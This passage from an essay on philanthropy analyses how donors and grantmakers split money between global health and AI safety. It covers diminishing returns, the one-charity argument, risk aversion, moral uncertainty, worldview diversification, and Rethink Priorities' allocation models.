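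A funder can apply this rule without knowing either full curve. It sets a funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will make a grant, and the staff for each cause approve every grant that meets it. In the example, the bar is about 0.11 units per million dollars. If the malaria team were turning down grants worth 0.14 while the AI team approved grants worth 0.07, the funder should move money to malaria until the two teams' bars were equal. With a $200 million budget, the best split is $160 million and $40 million, and the bar drops to about 0.08. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving both set such bars.

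The less effective cause's share of the budget depends on how much less effective it is and on how quickly returns diminish. One guess is that the good done grows with the square root of spending. Another, which the neglectedness test assumes, is that returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of spending does the same amount of additional good.

| Advantage of the better cause at equal funding | Its share with square-root returns | Its share with logarithmic returns |
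|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 80% | 67% |
| 10 times | 99% | 91% |
| 100 times | 99.99% | 99% |

Nobody has measured these curves for AI safety. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls logarithmic returns fairly conservative for altruistic projects and points out that a donor with a second million to give can find good uses for it if they take the time. Rethink Priorities' Portfolio Builder does this kind of calculation using assumptions its users choose.

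The table shows that diminishing returns justify a large share for both causes only when the two do fairly similar amounts of good per dollar at equal funding. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of the number of future lives, AI safety does 5,000 times as much good per dollar as nets. If that were its advantage at equal funding, a funder with $1 billion should spend about $200,000 on nets under logarithmic returns, and about $40 under square-root returns. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, which explains why the grantmaker divides its money, acknowledges that the argument for splitting is weaker when one option looks overwhelmingly better.

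The rule also fails if returns rise instead of falling. A research institute that needs $60 million to open may achieve nothing with $30 million. As an extreme case, suppose spending $x million on one cause does x² units of good, and spending $y million on the other does y². Dividing $100 million equally makes the marginal returns equal, but it does only 5,000 units of good, the least of any split, while giving everything to either cause would do 10,000. So a funder needs some idea whether a field is running out of good projects or has yet to reach a useful size, which can be hard to tell for a young field like alignment.

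### Landsburg's case for giving to one charity

Few donors have $100 million. Suppose a donor has $10,000, and other people have already given $50 million to each of the two causes in the square-root example. Her $10,000 would add about 0.0014 units of good in the first cause and 0.0007 in the second. It is far too small to noticeably change the marginal return in either, so she should give it all to the first. If other people have instead given $90 million to the first and $10 million to the second, her money would add about 0.0011 units in the first and 0.0016 in the second, so she should give it all to the second. The first cause is still the better one at any equal level of funding, but it already has more money than the best split would give it.

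If she split the gift equally, she would do a quarter less good than she could in the first situation and a sixth less in the second. Splitting would make sense only if she were very rich. If the causes start with $50 million each, the first $150 million of new money should go to the first cause before any goes to the second. If they start with $90 million and $10 million, the first $12.5 million should go to the second.

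In *Giving your all*, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) concluded that people who care only about the recipients should give everything to one charity. Suppose you plan to give $100 to the aid agency CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow, and then hear that a stranger has just given $100 to CARE. That probably wouldn't make you redirect today's gift to the American Cancer Society. But your own $100 does no more to meet CARE's needs than the stranger's did, so having given it is no better a reason to switch charities tomorrow.

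The mathematics is short. Let U be the total good, which depends on how much money each charity has. If small gifts of a, b and c go to three charities, then:

increase in U ≈ a × (marginal return of the first) + b × (marginal return of the second) + c × (marginal return of the third)

For a fixed total gift, this sum is largest when all the money goes to the charity with the highest marginal return. *The one charity theorem*, an online proof, adds that a small donor will almost never do best by splitting, since an exact tie between charities is overwhelmingly unlikely. But ties seem more likely where large funders give, because a funder that follows the equal-returns rule is trying to produce one. If it succeeds, a small donor can choose either cause, or both, and do practically the same amount of good.

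Whether splitting a budget does more good depends on the size of the gift compared with the budget it joins. The EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* makes an exception to backing one cause for very large gifts and for gifts to very small charities. For example, a group of three alignment researchers may badly need $4,000 of computing time but have no good use for another $6,000. Even a $10,000 donor should then give part of her money elsewhere.

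Landsburg's argument also assumes that the total gift is fixed. Felix Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, called this the argument's big flaw and said the assumption described nobody he knew. Someone who would give $100 to a single charity might give more if two causes appealed to her. Suppose the second does half as much good per dollar as the first and she splits her money equally. Splitting then does more good if it raises her total gift by more than a third, for example from $100 to $134. Salmon's objection doesn't change the mathematics, but it matters a good deal to charities deciding whether to treat one another as rivals.

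Landsburg's advice also runs into difficulty when many small donors follow it at once. Suppose 2,000 people with $10,000 each all see that the two causes have $90 million and $10 million. If they all give to the second, it ends up with $30 million, and the last several hundred donors would have done more good by giving to the first. The best use of their $20 million is $6 million for the first cause and $14 million for the second. They could each split their gift 30/70, but the result is the same if 600 of them give everything to the first and 1,400 give everything to the second. A movement can therefore have good reason to fund both causes even if none of its members has good reason to split a gift. The members only need a way to know what the others are giving.

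Most people split their gifts, and Landsburg suspected that they care more about their own satisfaction than about the people they help. In a job-market paper, Clair Null tested this with 200 real donors, who decided how to divide a gift between a charity they already supported and a set of international development charities. She matched their gifts at rates that varied by charity. Most donors still gave to several development charities with similar missions, giving up matching funds worth 25% of their gifts. Null attributes two-thirds of the splitting to "warm glow", the pleasure of giving to a variety of causes.

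A 2008 Econlib discussion of charity, partly inspired by Landsburg, argues that people who give for the warm glow feel it only because they believe they are improving the world. If so, learning how much good a split gives up might reduce that pleasure. But Null found that the remaining third of splitters had a different motive, which was to avoid risk in how much good their gifts would do.

### Why a donor is not like an investor

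A donor who ranks options purely by expected value is risk-neutral, so being unsure which cause is better gives her no reason to split. Suppose she thinks $10,000 for alignment research has a 60% chance of doing three units of good and a 40% chance of doing none, while the same money spent on nets is certain to do one unit. The expected value is 1.8 units for alignment, 1 for nets, and 1.4 for an even split. Her doubts about alignment have already lowered its expected value from 3 to 1.8, so if she also moves 40% of her money to nets because of them, she counts them twice.

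People make a similar mistake when they guess the colours of cards from a pack in which 60% are red. They guess red for 60% of the cards and black for the rest, which makes them right only 52% of the time. They would be right 60% of the time if they always guessed red.

Investors are still wise to spread their money, because for most of them losing half their savings would hurt more than gaining the same amount would help. The first $100,000 pays for food and rent, while the tenth $100,000 pays for luxuries. But the nine-hundredth child a donor saves matters as much as the first. Coefficient Giving also points out that philanthropy has no equivalent of going bankrupt, so philanthropists can take bigger risks than investors can. An article in Slate notes that people who own shares in both Google and Exxon do so for their own benefit, not to help both companies.

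An investor also bears her losses alone, whereas children at risk of malaria depend on everyone's donations together. If one donor gives nothing to nets this year, the children still have protection, because her gift would have paid for only a small part of it. To judge whether too much of the world's money is going to one cause, she has to look at what everyone is spending. If that total leaves nets short of money, she should give her whole donation budget to nets.

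### Risk aversion

Some philosophers think a donor may reasonably care about more than expected value. Lara Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, defends a rule for people who care more about what happens if things go badly than if they go well. Such a person starts from the worst possible result and adds each possible improvement, giving it less weight than its probability. She might, for example, square the probabilities, so that a 50% chance of something better counts as 25%.

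A donor has $200 to give and two charities to choose from. Each charity has an even chance of doing two units of good per $100, and otherwise does one. If she gives all the money to one charity, it does two units for certain, with a 50% chance of two more. The expected value is 3, but if she squares the probability of doing more than the guaranteed minimum, she values the gift at 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5. If she splits the money and the charities succeed or fail independently, she has a 75% chance of doing at least three units and a 25% chance of doing four. The expected value is still 3, but she values the gift at 2 + 0.5625 + 0.0625, or about 2.6. If she knows that exactly one charity will succeed, splitting guarantees three units, so she values it at 3. She would therefore accept a small loss of expected value to split her budget, especially when one charity is likely to succeed where the other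 fails.

James Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, replies that people should reject this kind of risk aversion when they are choosing for others. The following case gives a strong reason to agree with him. Suppose 100 people are in danger, and a donor can either save ten for certain or take an even chance of saving 22 or nobody. In both cases, luck decides who lives. Each person has a 10% chance of being saved under the first option and 11% under the second, so all of them would want her to take the gamble. If she refuses, her discomfort with risk lowers their chances. However, a donor might think that the outcome in which nobody is saved deserves extra weight for moral reasons, not because of how it makes her feel.

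Even if risk aversion is reasonable, it may not favour nets. The $200 calculation assumed no uncertainty about the rest of the world. Suppose the world is worth 100 units but has a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that would reduce its value to zero. A health programme would add one unit if there is no catastrophe, and a safety programme would cut the chance of catastrophe to 9.1%. Each adds 0.9 units of expected value, so a risk-neutral funder would be indifferent. For a funder who squares the probabilities, the health programme adds 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 units. The safety programme adds (0.909² − 0.9²) × 100, or about 1.63 units, which is about twice as much, because it makes the worst outcome less likely.

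Alignment research is therefore a risky use of the donor's own money, because it will probably make no difference, but it is also insurance for the world. Risk aversion would count against it if its main benefit were instead a small chance of turning a good future into an extraordinary one.

### Wanting to have made the difference oneself

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) use a version of Singer's pond example to distinguish wanting good to be done from wanting to be the one who does it. Two people see a child drowning, and there is room for only one rescuer. The weaker swimmer jumps in first because she wants to be the one who saves the child, even though the child would be safer if she let the other person go.

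They think something similar is happening when people split donations or choose global health over preventing extinction because it feels less risky. In one of their examples, a man with $1,000 to give is considering a malaria charity and a deworming charity, and thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Splitting the money would cut the chance that his gift achieves nothing from 50% to perhaps 25%. In another, a woman accepts that preventing extinction has the higher expected value, but her $1,000 has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing it. In both cases the risk is that the donor's own gift achieves nothing. The state of the world was already deeply uncertain, and a $1,000 gift to a health charity barely changes that.

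Greaves and colleagues use a coin toss to show why this matters. The table adapts their numbers.

| | Good in the world if heads | Good in the world if tails | What the donor adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | nothing |
| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
| Option B | 10 | 22 | 0 or 22 |

A donor who dislikes risk in her own contribution may choose A, since it adds 10 units whatever happens. But A leaves the world with an even chance of 10 or 20 units in total, and B leaves it with an even chance of 10 or 22. Anyone who cares only about how the world turns out would choose B, however much they dislike risk.

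Groups of such donors can do even worse. Suppose two people can each either save two lives for certain while doing harm equal to a tenth of a life, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both people choose the safe option, the net gain is 3.8 lives. If both gamble, they save four lives for certain. Each chooses the safe option to avoid being the one who saves nobody, so together they do less good than if neither had cared which of them saved the lives.

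The same thing can happen when people dislike not knowing the odds, which decision theorists call ambiguity aversion. A donor with this aversion may prefer nets to alignment grants because the odds for nets are better known. Greaves and colleagues reply that the odds of human extinction were already very unclear, and that there is no particular reason to think safety work makes them less clear. A donor who prefers nets for this reason is again looking at her own contribution.

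The argument about groups applies less clearly to AI. In the example with two donors, one person's failure guarantees the other's success. Alignment donors are more likely to fail together, because if advanced AI would have been safe anyway, none of them will have made a difference. Pooling their money makes the group more likely to make a difference, but still far from certain to. The coin toss example does not depend on pooling, and it is better evidence that wanting to make a difference can lead to different choices from wanting a better world. Neither example proves that a donor must maximise expected value, or that alignment has the higher expected value. The odds of one in a trillion trillion are also far longer than the roughly one in 100 billion that Greaves and MacAskill's own estimate implies for a $1,000 gift to AI safety.

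Greaves and colleagues suggest that many people who give this way want their own lives to be meaningful. A donor who saved a few children can point to what she achieved, whereas one who funded alignment will probably never know whether it mattered. They say this motive isn't pure benevolence and fits poorly with a stated aim of doing the most good, though they don't claim it is always wrong. They also accept that some people choose global health because they doubt that work on preventing extinction has the higher expected value, or because they feel that compassion or justice gives people who are already suffering a stronger claim.

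### Learning and keeping options open

A funder that expects to give for many years can also split its budget to learn whether a new cause works. Suppose it has $100 million a year for ten years and a reliable cause that does one unit of good per million. A new cause has a 20% chance of doing three units per million and an 80% chance of doing nothing, so its expected value is only 0.6 units per million. A funder with a single year's budget should ignore it. But suppose spending $10 million on the new cause in the first year would show whether it works. That does four fewer expected units of good than spending the money on the reliable cause. If the test succeeds, the funder can move the $900 million for the next nine years to the new cause and do 1,800 more units of good. With a 20% chance of success, the expected gain is 360 units.

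Brian Tomasik compares this to the problem of when to explore and when to exploit, where the best strategies sometimes include trying options that look inferior in case they turn out to be better. He applies the argument only to cases where the donor learns the results, rather than those where she can only "give and hope it works". This is a serious limit for AI safety, where a funder can measure only intermediate results. In the example, a test that showed nothing would be a loss of four units. The test would also be of little use to most small donors, who have no later millions to redirect, though they can learn from what large funders publish.

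Coefficient Giving offers other practical reasons for working in more than one area. Its views have changed a good deal over the past decade, and if they change again, it can expand quickly in fields where it already has staff and contacts. Lessons from an established field can improve its work in a newer one. It also finds that working on a range of causes attracts staff with different perspectives and makes blind spots less likely.

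These reasons apply to institutions, and Coefficient Giving accepts that smaller donors may do better to concentrate on one area. Snowden likewise thinks the most persuasive reasons for splitting apply to large grantmakers, not typical individuals. Even for a grantmaker, these reasons justify keeping a capable team in each field more clearly than they justify any particular share of the budget. Once the team is in place, giving it another $50 million has to be justified by the good the money would do.

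## How can a budget be divided between moral views that share no common scale?

A funder can equalise marginal returns only if it measures both causes in the same units, and people who disagree about bed nets and AI alignment often disagree about the units. Suppose two donors both accept Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures for AI safety. One counts only people alive today, so she gives to nets. The other also counts future people, so he thinks AI safety does 5,000 times as much good as nets. They already agree about the evidence, so better evidence about nets or AI would not settle their dispute.

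Many people see some force in both positions. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral view is right rather than about facts. Newberry and Ord (2021) note in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that Catholic theologians wrote about the problem in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but that philosophers then paid it little serious attention until the end of the twentieth.

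### Two scales, two answers

Suppose a donor is 60% confident in the view that only present people count and 40% confident in the long-run view. She could calculate an expected value, as with any other uncertainty, but she would first have to decide how a unit of good on one view compares with a unit on the other. She might assume that saving a life today is equally valuable on both views, or that humanity's survival is equally valuable on both. The table shows the good done by $1 million under each assumption, if nets save one life per $5,000 and the same cautious figures are used for AI safety.

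| Assumed equal on both views | Cause | Present view | Long-run view | Weighted 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving a life today (units: lives) | Nets | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| | AI safety | 80 | 1,000,000 | about 400,000 |
| Humanity's survival (units: billionths of its value) | Nets | 25 | 0.002 | 15 |
| | AI safety | 10 | 10 | 10 |

AI safety wins by 2,000 to one on the first scale and nets win by three to two on the second, even though the facts and the donor's confidence in each view are the same.

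The first scale seems more natural here, since the long-run view can look like the present view with more people added. But someone who holds the present view may think that our duties to living people are far more serious than a longtermist would allow, and neither view provides a way to measure how much more. Philosophers call two views incommensurable if there is no common scale for comparing them. One could try to choose the best scale, but Michael St Jules argues, in a comment on Sempere's *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), that this is basically the original problem again.

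### Karnofsky's case for backing several worldviews

Large funders have to divide their money whether or not philosophers find a common scale. In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Holden Karnofsky defended worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to evaluate, that favours a certain kind of giving. A worldview combines opinions about facts, morality and method (such as how far to trust a rough expected-value calculation).

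Karnofsky first made the case against this policy, using farm animals as his example. By his estimates, $100 given to a malaria charity bought one extra year of human life, and one cent spent on campaigns against cages did as much for hens as a full year of life. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and none if hens don't matter. The two causes are about equal only if the true value of a hen falls within a narrow range, so one is probably far better than the other. A funder maximising expected value might then back its best guess, and even a 1% chance of being right could be enough if the payoff were 10,000 times larger.

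Karnofsky answered that his uncertainty was of a different kind. Intelligent people who know the arguments for each worldview still reject it, and he could imagine any of the leading worldviews looking best to him after more careful thought. He therefore saw them as "in the same ballpark of expected value", which made diminishing returns a reason to divide the money. He admitted that this kind of uncertainty was difficult to model formally. The move from uncertainty to similar expected value is also the weakest step in the essay. Disagreement among thoughtful people is a reason for lower confidence in each worldview, but it doesn't reduce a 5,000-fold difference to a small one, and Karnofsky accepted that a gap of several orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns.

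Another of his arguments doesn't need a common scale. Ten people each care about a different cause, and one of them will receive a fortune. Before they know who it will be, they can agree on how the winner must spend it. Karnofsky guessed that in causes like AI risk, beyond a certain level of funding, ten times as much money does only about twice as much good. So if a tenth of the fortune does one unit of good by each person's own standard, the whole fortune does about two. Without an agreement, the winner can spend everything on her own cause, which gives each person a one-in-ten chance of two units. If they agree to divide the money equally, each is certain to get one. They should all agree, although the winner will do half as much for her own cause as she could have.

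Karnofsky called this reasoning from behind a "veil of ignorance". The argument works only if returns diminish. If ten times the money did ten times the good, each person could expect one unit with or without the agreement, and only people who dislike risk would have a reason to share. The argument also gives each of the ten causes an equal place in the agreement, so it will not persuade someone who thinks one of them rests on a mistake.

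In the essay, Karnofsky did not think worldview diversification made sense for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for someone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. He also did not say how large each worldview's share should be. In practice, his staff funded each cause until returns fell sharply or the money could clearly do more elsewhere, and they roughly compared the value of grants with that of giving cash to poor people.

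### The 2025 restatement

Coefficient Giving now works with four worldviews. The first, global health and wellbeing, generally favours measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people. The second, global catastrophic risk, includes AI safety and covers events that could permanently limit humanity's potential. The third emphasises scientific and technological progress, and the fourth emphasises animal welfare.

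In 2016 Karnofsky suggested that worldviews might be incommensurable, mainly as a reason to doubt his own expected-value argument. In the restatement, incommensurability is the main reason for dividing the money. Coefficient Giving argues that the worldviews differ on what kind of thing matters, as well as how much. For example, someone who values reciprocity and social bonds among people living now has no obvious way to weigh them against total welfare over millions of years. The grantmaker therefore allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that it "will fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It calls its position on incommensurability controversial and says it has no precise formula for the shares.

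This argument covers only part of the dispute between nets and alignment. Someone who counts only people alive today could put AI safety first if she thought that $1 billion would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. She and a supporter of nets would then disagree about a fact, and both could measure the answer in lives saved among people alive today. The two worldviews differ on many such facts as well as on moral questions, and the lack of a common scale is a reason to divide money only when the disagreement is moral.

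Coefficient Giving advises that smaller donors, and donors with more conviction, may choose a single area. This advice follows more easily from diminishing returns than from incommensurability. A person with $10,000 may be as unsure what matters as a foundation with $10 billion, and if fairness between moral views is a reason for the foundation to divide its money, it seems to be a reason for her to divide hers too. Karnofsky's veil of ignorance avoids this problem because the agreement made behind it places duties only on whoever ends up with outsized resources.

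### One donor, several rules

Philosophers have proposed more exact rules for acting under moral uncertainty. Lloyd compares them in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, using the case of an investment banker who plans to donate most of her lifetime earnings. She is 60% confident in a moral view that puts global health charities first and 40% confident in one that puts future generations first. In Lloyd's example, the charities for future generations fight climate change, but the reasoning is the same if they fund alignment research. The table gives her best division under each rule. Unless otherwise stated, it assumes that returns don't diminish.

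| Rule | Health | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likelier view | 100% | 0% |
| The same rule, if the health view has two versions at 30% each | 0% | 100% |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness, equal stakes | 100% | 0% |
| The same rule, if a life saved today counts equally on both views | 0% | 100% |
| Divide in proportion to confidence | 60% | 40% |
| Nash bargaining, neither side averse to risk | 60% | 40% |
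| Nash bargaining, health side averse to risk | 50% | 50% |

The rule of following the likelier view is easy to apply, but its result depends on how one counts views. Suppose the banker realises that her 60% is split between two slightly different theories, both of which favour health charities. The long-run view is now the likeliest single theory, so all her money moves to alignment, although she is as confident as before that health should come first. She could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right, which is still health. Newberry and Ord object that this ignores how much is at stake. She would give everything to health even if the choice hardly mattered on the health view and mattered enormously on the long-run view.

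Maximising expected choiceworthiness does take account of the stakes. The choiceworthiness of an action, on a given moral view, is the strength of the reasons for it. The donor multiplies it by her confidence in that view and adds up the results. Lloyd supposes that, on each view, a dollar does five times as much good in the favoured cause as in the other. If h% of the money goes to health:

expected choiceworthiness = 0.6 × (100 + 4h) + 0.4 × (500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h

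This rises up to h = 100, so health gets everything. With unequal stakes, the result can easily reverse. If a life saved today counts equally on both views, as in the first half of the earlier table, alignment gets everything, even if the donor gives the long-run view only a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right. This is the problem of fanaticism again, but the tiny probability now applies to a moral theory instead of an event.

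Some philosophers try to prevent this by rescaling the views so that the options vary equally in value on each one. In the banker's case, the whole budget then goes to health, because 60% is more than 40%. With constant returns, the rule therefore produces an even or 60/40 split only by coincidence, and a modest change in the scale can move the whole budget from one cause to the other.

### Dividing in proportion

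Lloyd thinks the banker should give 60% to health and 40% to future generations. He imagines that each moral view has its own agent, who owns a share of the banker's money equal to her confidence in that view. The agents can spend their shares or trade with each other. Here they have nothing to trade, so each gives to a different cause. Lloyd developed this model independently of Karnofsky, who had sketched some of the same ideas, and of Plant (2022), whose *Wheeling and dealing* describes bargaining between agents given shares in the same way.

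The rule looks like the card player's mistake. If one of the two views is correct, the rule sends an average of 52% of the money to the right cause, while giving everything to health would send an average of 60%. Lloyd agrees that people who split in proportion when uncertain about facts are often biased. Investors whose provider offers four bond funds and one share fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four share funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into shares. But he says that his intuition about the moral case holds up much better on reflection, and that moral uncertainty differs from uncertainty about facts in several ways.

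Comparing 52% with 60% assumes the common scale that the donor lacks, because it treats a misdirected dollar as equally bad on both views. But without that scale, she also can't show that 60/40 does more good than 70/30, so her reason for dividing in proportion has to be that it is a fair way to treat views she takes seriously.

### Bargaining and the moral parliament

A donor could also let the division come out of a negotiation. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat her as if different parts of her, each committed to a different moral theory, were bargaining over what to do. They use a version of the Nash solution, a standard tool of bargaining theory. For the banker, it selects the division that maximises:

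(gain to the health side)^0.6 × (gain to the future side)^0.4

A gain is the improvement on what would happen if the talks failed. The talks are imaginary, so the philosopher has to decide what failure would mean. One possibility is a lottery that gives the health side a 60% chance of controlling the whole budget. If neither side minds risk, 60/40 is the only fixed division that both like at least as much as the lottery.

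A side that dislikes risk does worse. In Lloyd's example, the health side would accept a guaranteed 36% of the money in place of a 60% chance of all of it, and ends up with about half. Lloyd sees no reason why a moral view's attitude to risk should affect its share. But the same numbers could instead mean that returns diminish faster in health than in alignment, in which case it seems sensible for health to get less.

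According to Lloyd, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves tentatively preferred maximising expected choiceworthiness in 2019. In the published abstract, they compare their model with a version of that rule that sets the scale by formula, but leave open which is better.

The moral parliament is a looser form of bargaining, which Bostrom (2009) sketched as "a kind of metaphor" from his work with Toby Ord. In Newberry and Ord's version, the banker would have 60 delegates for the health view and 40 for the long-run view. The delegates negotiate in the belief that each proposal's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even the majority has a reason to make concessions. In fact, the proposal with the most votes wins, but the delegates are imaginary and are assumed never to learn this. If they all hold out for their favourite cause, health gets everything by 60 votes to 40. If both sides prefer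 a guaranteed share to a gamble, they are likely to agree on a split and vote for that.

With three or more views, a parliament's majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose equal numbers of delegates rank the causes as follows: health, alignment, animals; alignment, animals, health; and animals, health, alignment. Two-thirds prefer health to alignment, two-thirds prefer alignment to animals, and two-thirds prefer animals to health. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, but think something like it is close to unavoidable if fanaticism is to be escaped.

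### What the two sides can trade

Agents who hold fixed shares of a budget can often all do better by trading. Suppose a foundation has $100 million a year and gives $60 million to a health team and $40 million to an alignment team. Each $1 million in health grants does three units of good this year and one next year, by the health team's standard. Each $1 million in alignment grants does one unit this year and three next year, by the alignment team's standard. Nobody knows how to compare the two kinds of unit.

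| Arrangement | Health good over two years | Alignment good over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares each year | 240 | 160 |
| Alignment lends health $40m this year and gets $40m back next year | 320 | 240 |
| Each team spends all its money in its better year | 360 | 240 |

Under the loan, both teams do more good by their own standards, so the foundation can approve it without comparing those standards. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits someone and makes nobody worse off. In an example of Lloyd's with equal shares and an extra cause that both sides value a little, a similar trade raises each side's total from 750 to 1,100.

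An individual can also trade between views. Lloyd describes Kathleen, who has to choose a career and decide where to donate. Suppose that on the long-run view, the world most needs her labour as a researcher, and on the health view, it most needs her money. With fixed shares, she would divide both her time and her donations between the two views. She could instead spend more of her time on research for the future and give all her spare income to global health. The trade may fail if research requires a full-time career, because the agent for the long-run view may not have enough money to buy all her working hours. She would then do better to take a well-paid job and divide her donations.

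The sides gain most from compromising when each thinks the other's favourite project is harmful. In another of Lloyd's cases, two agents each have 50 units of money and a favourite project that does 10 units of good per unit of money by their own standard and 10 units of harm by the other's. If each funds their favourite, the good and harm cancel and both score zero. If they both fund a third project that each rates at nine units of good per unit of money, both score 900.

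To find such trades, people have to consider several decisions together. Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament that votes on one question at a time will miss deals in which one side concedes something minor now in return for something important later. Putting every decision into a single vote would solve this, but nobody could work out the result.

### Are the shares arbitrary?

Worldview diversification is easy to criticise because it has no formula for dividing the budget. Coefficient Giving says its shares reflect how credible it finds each worldview, but nobody can check a credibility figure the way they can check a forecast. The number of worldviews is also partly a matter of choice. Suppose four worldviews, including global health, each received a quarter of the money. If the grantmaker then divided global health into two worldviews and kept the split equal, health's share would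 rise from 25% to 40%.

This worry is realistic because people who fund global health disagree about values among themselves. The Happier Lives Institute's *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy’s Cause Prioritisation Framework* argues that the grantmaker relied on opposing theories of wellbeing when it compared better health with higher income. It also says the grantmaker gave no reasons for its assumptions about how bad death is, which matter a great deal when the main benefit is saving children under five. The institute thinks that a commitment to fund every plausible worldview pushes the grantmaker to adopt more of them.

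Shares based on confidence are less vulnerable to this than equal shares. If a funder splits its 60% confidence in the health view between two versions at 30% each, health still gets 60% in total. Choosing 60% over 50% is still hard to justify. But a funder that declined to divide its budget for this reason would have to choose a common scale instead, and the earlier table shows that this choice can move the entire budget from one cause to the other.

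### Prices that change from year to year

Nuño Sempere, a researcher who works on estimating the relative value of projects, makes a more precise objection by showing that fixed annual shares imply inconsistent relative values. In the example of the two teams, the foundation could move $1 million from alignment to health this year, losing one unit of alignment good and gaining three units of health good. By declining, it acts as if one alignment unit were worth at least three health units. Next year, when it declines to move $1 million the other way, it acts as if one alignment unit were worth at most a third of a health unit. If the units were lives, the foundation would be treating one expected future life as worth at least three children this year and at most a third of a child next year. Its values haven't changed, and this inconsistency makes the trade in the table possible.

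Sempere directs this at a simplified scheme and says he has little insight into how the grantmaker works. But he quotes a 2018 post in which the grantmaker planned to give each pool of money its own standards. The same post proposed an exception for "outlier" opportunities, where one worldview could gain enormously at a modest loss to another. That exception would allow the largest trades but miss smaller ones, perhaps including the one in the table.

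Sempere would prefer the funder to decide how much it values each kind of outcome and then equalise marginal returns across causes and years. He estimates that developing better comparisons would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions. He concedes that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative longtermist work, although fairly advanced for global health. In the comments on his essay, St Jules objects that this assumes away much of the problem, since someone may hold several moral views with no uniquely best way to combine them. Sempere answers that the money came from one person, who could ask himself what he valued. Richard Ngo replies that one person may well hold several worldviews.

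The inconsistency does not prove that a common scale exists, because the two teams could agree on a fixed exchange rate and take every trade available at that rate without believing that it measured the true value of a life. But they would have to settle on a rate. In the example, if the alignment team lends $40 million this year, both teams gain from any repayment between about $13 million and $60 million. Sempere complains that a negotiated rate would depend on accidents such as which side bargains harder. Lloyd's answer is a rule that chooses, from the efficient deals acceptable to both sides, one that leaves neither side near the bottom of its own ranking. He calls this rule promising but not necessarily the best.

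Ngo points out that the teams may not need a rate. A single worldview with a fixed annual budget would waste opportunities in the same way, and each team can avoid much of the waste by moving its own money between years. In the example this works even better than the loan (see the last row of the table), but the foundation has to spend $120 million this year and $80 million next year. A foundation with an endowment can do that, though grantees may find the swings harder to handle. Karthik Tadepalli, another commenter, notes that organisations struggle to operate if funding for their field jumps from $20 million one year to $300 million the next. Sempere suggests adjusting the shares every few years instead.

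Loans between teams also carry the risk that the borrower will never repay. Ngo imagines supporters of AI safety becoming more alarmed every year and borrowing more and more from the budget for farm animals, with a promise to repay when they become less alarmed. They may never become less alarmed, and the separate budgets exist partly to protect other causes in case the alarm is mistaken. The same could happen to a budget for saving children. Lenders face another risk under Lloyd's model, because he thinks a side's rights under an old deal should shrink if the donor loses confidence in its moral view. An alignment team that gave up money this year might then get little of it back. Ngo suggests that the side that wants to borrow should say in advance what evidence would make it more or less alarmed, though he admits this would take a good deal of new work.

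## What do published allocation models recommend?

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within effective altruism, has made the main public attempt to turn these rules into percentages. When it announced its Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026, it estimated that only 2% of the movement's prioritisation resources in 2025 went to comparing specific interventions across causes, and that the other 98% went to ranking whole cause areas by rough tests such as neglectedness or to finding the best programmes within one area (Rethink Priorities, 2026). Rethink Priorities raises money for the research it says is scarce, but even its critics accept that nobody else is building models like these.

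### The tools of 2023 and 2024

Rethink Priorities released the Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model in 2023 with a series of essays examining whether maximising expected value commits a donor to putting existential risk above everything else. A user picks a project and enters a range for each uncertain quantity, such as the chance that the project has any effect. The software repeatedly draws random values from those ranges and calculates how much good the project does per dollar across all the draws. The model helps a donor rank projects but doesn't divide a budget between them.

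Two tools from 2024 recommend how to divide a budget. In the Portfolio Builder, a user sets the budget, the rate at which returns diminish in each cause, the value of different outcomes and an attitude to risk, and the tool calculates the best split from these. The Moral Parliament Tool runs a parliament like Newberry and Ord's. A user chooses the delegates and a decision rule, and the tool scores a list of projects on each moral view and applies the rule to produce a budget. Introducing both tools in *An Introduction to the CRAFT Sequence*, Bob Fischer (2024) asked which assumptions favour putting everything into one opportunity and which favour diversifying. Users had to supply most of the assumptions themselves, but for the Cross-Cause Fund, Rethink Priorities chose its own and began moving money based on them.

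### Choosing and rating the funds

The Cross-Cause Fund pools donations and passes them on to other funds, of which there were eight at launch. Two work on global health: GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund. Three work on animal welfare: the EA Animal Welfare Fund and two run by the Navigation Fund, one of them for cage-free campaigns. Three work on catastrophic risks: Sentinel Bio on biosecurity, and two run by Longview Philanthropy, one on nuclear weapons policy and one on AI safety.

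Rethink Priorities wanted at least one fund in each of the three causes, and only funds whose grantmakers it trusted and whose cost-effectiveness it could estimate. It also favoured funds its first users were likely to be considering. As an American public charity, it can't support political candidates, so it left out political giving.

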